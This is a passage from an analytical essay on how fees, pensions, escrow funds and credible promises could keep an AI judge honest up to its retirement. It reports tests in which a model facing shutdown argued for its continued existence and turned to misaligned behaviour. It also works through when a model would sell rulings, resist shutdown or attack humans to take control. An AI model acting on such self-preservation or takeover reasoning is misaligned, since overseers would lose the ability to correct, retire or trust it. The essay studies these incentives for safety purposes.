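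### What a model could have to lose

The 2 cents go to the operator, who usually outlasts the model and can keep earning fees with its replacement. The model's retirement therefore makes a ruling easier to buy only if the model has goals of its own. Even then, the fees deter the model from selling a ruling only if they help it achieve those goals.

Money matters to a model that wants something money can buy and expects somebody to buy it after the model has stopped running. A model that wanted to reduce animal suffering might qualify. One that cares only about scoring well on its current task would have no use for savings. Today's models also can't legally own money, as Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. If the head of OpenAI emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that a model was using, the law wouldn't stop him,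 because by default the coins would already be his.

A model might instead want to keep running. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports signs of this in fictional test scenarios. When Claude Opus 4 faced being switched off and replaced, it argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no ethical options, it turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". The tests were designed to leave the model few options, and nobody offered it a bribe, so they are weak evidence about how it would judge a dispute. Before actually retiring an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, Anthropic interviewed it and found it generally neutral about being retired.

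Even a strong wish to keep running would make a judge honest only if honesty prolonged its service. Developers retire good models along with bad ones, and once they set a retirement date, good conduct won't normally postpone it. The wish could also make the judge easier to corrupt, if a briber could credibly offer to run a copy somewhere else.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't commit to acting on them. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

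These promises may make retirement less alarming to a model, but they don't deter it from selling a ruling, because Anthropic would keep a corrupt judge's weights too. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a developer who satisfies an AI's wishes unconditionally has less to bargain with. To create a stake, Anthropic could offer honest models something extra, such as a chance to run again. But if a model's wishes matter morally, it may be wrong to grant them only in return for good behaviour.

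The judge could also care about what happens after it is replaced and expect its successor to share its goals. It would then have a stake in future work even during its last case, much as the owner of a family firm may protect the firm's name for the children. Suppose that each successor earns $12,000 in fees during its service, that the judge values those fees as its own if the successor shares its goals, and that clients would abandon the successors if they discovered the judge's false ruling. If each model has a 30% chance of sharing its predecessor's goals, the judge has about $5,140 at stake in its last case, counting all later successors. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would refuse bribes up to about $2,570. If the chance of shared goals were 5%, the limit would be about $316.

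Nobody knows how likely an AI's successor is to share its goals. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), an essay on bargaining with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris note that shared goals don't help if the AI's wishes concern only itself, and that training may produce different goals each time. Affonso's results also suggest that behaviour can change a great deal between generations.

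Stastny and colleagues worry about models that would help their successors seize power. They suggest that developers could change the training data between generations so that misaligned models are less likely to share goals. This precaution is sensible, but it would also weaken a retiring judge's reason to protect its successor's reputation.

### A pension for the last case

Employers can give workers a reason to stay honest through a known last day by holding back some pay until after it. In Becker and Stigler's scheme, an enforcer gets a pension after retiring but forfeits it if caught taking bribes. The enforcer therefore still has the pension to lose on the final case, when no future fees remain.

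Let P be a pension due one case after the last, with the other symbols as before. If the judge has no other bond, the honesty condition for the last case is

b ≤ qδP

The judge needs a pension of about $808 to refuse $400 with an even chance of discovery and a discount factor of 0.99. The pension is worth less in earlier cases because it is further away, but a net fee of about $8 per case makes up the difference. The judge then has $800 at stake in every case, including the last. An entry fee of $808 would recover the whole cost of the arrangement, and the judge would be like someone who had posted a bond and received interest on it.

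The pension should come late enough for clients to discover a false ruling. If they have a 10% chance of discovering one within a month and a 50% chance within two years, a pension paid after a month has to be worth $4,000 to deter the $400 bribe, while one paid after two years needs to be worth only $800 in today's money. Nalebuff and Zeckhauser (1985) mention the general advantage in *Pensions and the Retirement Decision* that late payment lets a worker's reward depend on what happens later.

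The fund must also outweigh all the bribes that the judge could take before anyone discovers the first. If a retiring model could sell 50 rulings at $400 each in its last week, and a single audit had an even chance of exposing them all, the fund would need to hold $40,000.

A judge that doubts it will receive its pension has less to lose by being dishonest. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies similar reasoning about pay to American police officers, but also describes state and municipal pension systems as "frighteningly underfunded".

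The judge may also fear a false accusation. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) starts from a simple model in which a firm should hardly watch its workers, because it can take a large bond from each and rely on the small chance that ordinary management will reveal a cheat. Real firms instead spend heavily on supervision and rarely use explicit bonds. One possible reason is that a firm holding a bond gains by accusing an honest worker. Giving forfeited bonds to charity doesn't fully solve this, because the firm could still threaten to give away a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay.

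They doubt that false accusations are why most employers don't use bonds, and put more weight on worker morale and on laws against penalty clauses. But a retired model, unlike a human worker, can't complain to colleagues or go to court, and its operator could avoid paying the pension by declaring one old ruling corrupt. Someone other than the operator would have to hold the money and decide whether the model had earned it.

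### Who would hold the money

Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation whose trustees represent the interests of AI systems. A developer would offer to donate money to the foundation if a misaligned model stops sabotaging safety research, reveals how it is dangerous or reports security flaws it has found. The trustees would then spend the money as the model wishes, as long as this does no harm. The same foundation could hold a pension for an AI judge, to be paid out after the judge is replaced.

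Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for many years, until better tools could show whether the model had kept its side of the deal. Developers would therefore have to preserve the relevant records. This arrangement would suit a judge in one respect, because investigators might eventually recognise a false ruling that nobody could prove at the time.

However, the model would have to be patient. Suppose it discounts the future at 10% a year and will get its pension in 20 years, and that investigators are certain to have discovered any corruption by then. It would need a pension of about $2,690 to refuse $400 today. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that anyone will pay, it would need about $13,450. Stastny and colleagues accept that a developer can make up for the model's doubt by offering more, but warn that an implausibly large offer may look false.

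*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) describes a scheme that relies on individuals instead of a new institution. Nardo credits the scheme to a discussion with Gabriel Weil. The developer signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each of them publicly recommends that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay them if the AI behaves as promised. They also promise the AI that they will spend the money as it asks. If the developer doesn't pay, these people can sue, which the AI can't. No court would enforce their promise to the AI, so the AI would spread the risk among people in several countries.

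Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility would come from the particular people involved and little from the legal arrangement. In the discussion below the proposal, Stephen Fowler objects that it isn't in humanity's interest for prominent researchers to feel obligated to an AI, and that such deals give a manipulative system more ways to influence people. Keeping a judge's pension fund small and spending it on ordinary charities would reduce this danger, but might also make the pension worthless to many models.

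Salib and Simon Goldstein would go further by giving sufficiently capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A retired AI judge could then own its pension, if the law still recognised the judge after its operator switched it off. Nardo doubts that legal personhood for AI is desirable and thinks it probably won't be achievable within five to ten years.

*A taxonomy of barriers* recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete and check quickly, such as paying a model to reveal evidence of its own misalignment. A deal for years of honest rulings from a judge is much harder to make, because false rulings are so hard to detect.

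The model also has to want the same thing when it hears a case as when it agreed to the deal. Nardo concedes that today's models have nothing like a continuous identity over several years. They also don't normally remember earlier conversations, so a judge might hear a case without knowing that it had a pension to lose. Stastny and colleagues suggest summarizing the deal in later prompts or training the model on documents about it. Even an inconsistent model might respond to an incentive, and *A taxonomy of barriers* requires only that the model behave better when people offer it a deal and care whether they follow through.

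### Why a model might not believe the promise

A model can't check a pension contract the way a human judge can, by asking a lawyer or talking to retired colleagues. It sees only what its developer and users choose to show it, and any of them could have invented the contract. Researchers routinely test models in made-up situations. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that no law prevents people from defrauding an AI.

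Nardo admits to having no clever solution to this, but expects AI systems with broad access to the outside world to find promises more credible. A developer could easily fake an email from a trusted person, but would find it harder to fake a live video call and everything else the system might check. An AI judge that reads only the files in each case would have little to check.

Forethought develops Lukas Finnveden's suggestion that AI companies adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with their models. Under Forethought's draft policy, a company reserves a pair of special tags for statements it promises are true. Only a few authorised employees may use the tags, and software removes them from anything customers send. The company logs each use and publishes a quarterly compliance report. It could still test models with false statements elsewhere, and in rare cases inside the tags,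 if it had trained the model in question to expect this.

The company would also save models' weights, along with the prompts from any experiment that deceived them, so that it could compensate the models later. A model might learn about the policy from public discussion in its training text, which would be hard, though not impossible, for the company to fake. An operator that rents its judge from a developer couldn't use the tags itself, so the developer would have to make the promise on the operator's behalf.

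Any such policy limits how developers can use staged last cases to test a judge. A judge that has learned about many fake retirements and fake offers has good reason to doubt both a real pension and a bribe. The shop owner can't easily prove that she will pay, and the judge can't sue her if she doesn't. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that her offer is real and she will keep her word, her $400 is worth $80 to it. Frequent tests with fake bribes could therefore discourage a judge from accepting real ones, but also weaken its trust in the pension.

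Filan asked Salib why reputation couldn't take the place of contracts. People rarely sue over small purchases, but a company that cheats its customers can expect public complaints. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but said it works on top of a legal system. Without one, he said, Apple couldn't enforce its large contracts, and anyone with the passwords to its bank accounts could take the money. Salib said that trade does exist without law, but it tends to be small and to take place in close communities where the same people deal with one another repeatedly.

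Filan estimated that his own informal arrangements work about 80% of the time. That would be good enough for a small pension. If the judge is 80% confident that the promise will be kept, the pension has to rise only from $808 to about $1,010. But a promise becomes more tempting to break as the sum grows, so reputation protects larger pensions less well.

The developer's reputation also gives a retiring model little protection, because the model won't be there to complain or to refuse the next deal. Later models might do so on its behalf if they learn that the developer cheated their predecessors. Stastny and colleagues want developers to build a record of kept promises, starting with deals in which they can pay immediately. The developer would then have its own stake in future bargains, and the honesty condition would apply to it too. Models would have to be able to trust the record, but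 the developer could falsify it or keep it out of their training text.

### A payoff that leaves nobody to punish

All of these arrangements assume that someone will still be able to dismiss the judge or withhold its pension after a false ruling. Suppose a judge has to decide who owns the company that operates it, and one side has promised to keep the judge in service for years if that side wins. A false ruling would put that side in charge, and the people who might have punished the judge could no longer do so.

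Let s be the chance that a dishonest ruling removes everyone who could punish it. The honesty condition becomes

b ≤ (1 − s) q [D + stake in future work]

If the judge has $1 billion at stake and a 50% chance of being caught, it normally refuses bribes of up to $500 million. When s is 99%, the limit falls to $5 million. When s is 100%, the expected punishment is zero, and no fee, bond or pension can raise it. The parties can avoid this case by sending disputes about the operator to an unrelated judge, but they could do little about an AI system powerful enough to escape human control.

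Salib and Goldstein model that danger as a prisoner's dilemma between people and a capable AI whose goals partly conflict with theirs. Under current law, a developer that discovers the conflict can switch the AI off or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to resist, and each side has a reason to attack first. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the attack could kill the people who would enforce it.

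Their answer is ordinary trade. An AI with legal rights could, for example, buy computing time from people and pay for it with medical research. Courts could enforce a contract like that, since breaking it wouldn't bring down the legal system. Both sides would gain and could trade again the next day, whereas they could fight a decisive war only once. If V is what the AI would lose by having nobody left to trade with, the condition is

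b ≤ (1 − s) q [D + stake in future work] + sV

The AI now has something to lose even when s is 1, because winning would destroy its future trade. This improves on a threat of punishment, since the loss doesn't depend on anyone detecting the attack or surviving it.

However, the argument only works if the AI expects to keep trading for a long time. If a successful attack is worth 100 times as much to the AI as a day's trade, even a perfectly patient AI must expect more than 100 further days of trading to prefer peace. A model with 60 days' notice would attack if it was sure to succeed. Salib's argument assumes a game with no known end, but published retirement dates give the AI a known one. The AI would regain some of its incentive to stay peaceful if it had property it could still benefit from after retirement, or a successor with the same goals.

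V also depends on what people have to offer. Salib accepts that an AI with nothing to fear from people would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, and that the outcome would then depend partly on how much it valued trade with them. An AI that could make everything it now buys from people would lose little by removing them, and might gain the resources they use.

Stastny and colleagues think that very powerful AI systems may ignore offers. If an AI values control of the future in proportion to its share, and has a 1% chance of seizing all of it, people would have to offer it at least a 1% share to cooperate. If it is only 50% confident that they will keep their promise, they would have to offer 2%. At that level of confidence, even a promise of everything wouldn't be enough once its chance of success passed 50%. An AI with modest wishes might accept far less, and could remain willing to bargain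 for longer. Stastny and colleagues would therefore approach AI systems early, while the systems' chance of gaining significant control is still no more than about 1%.
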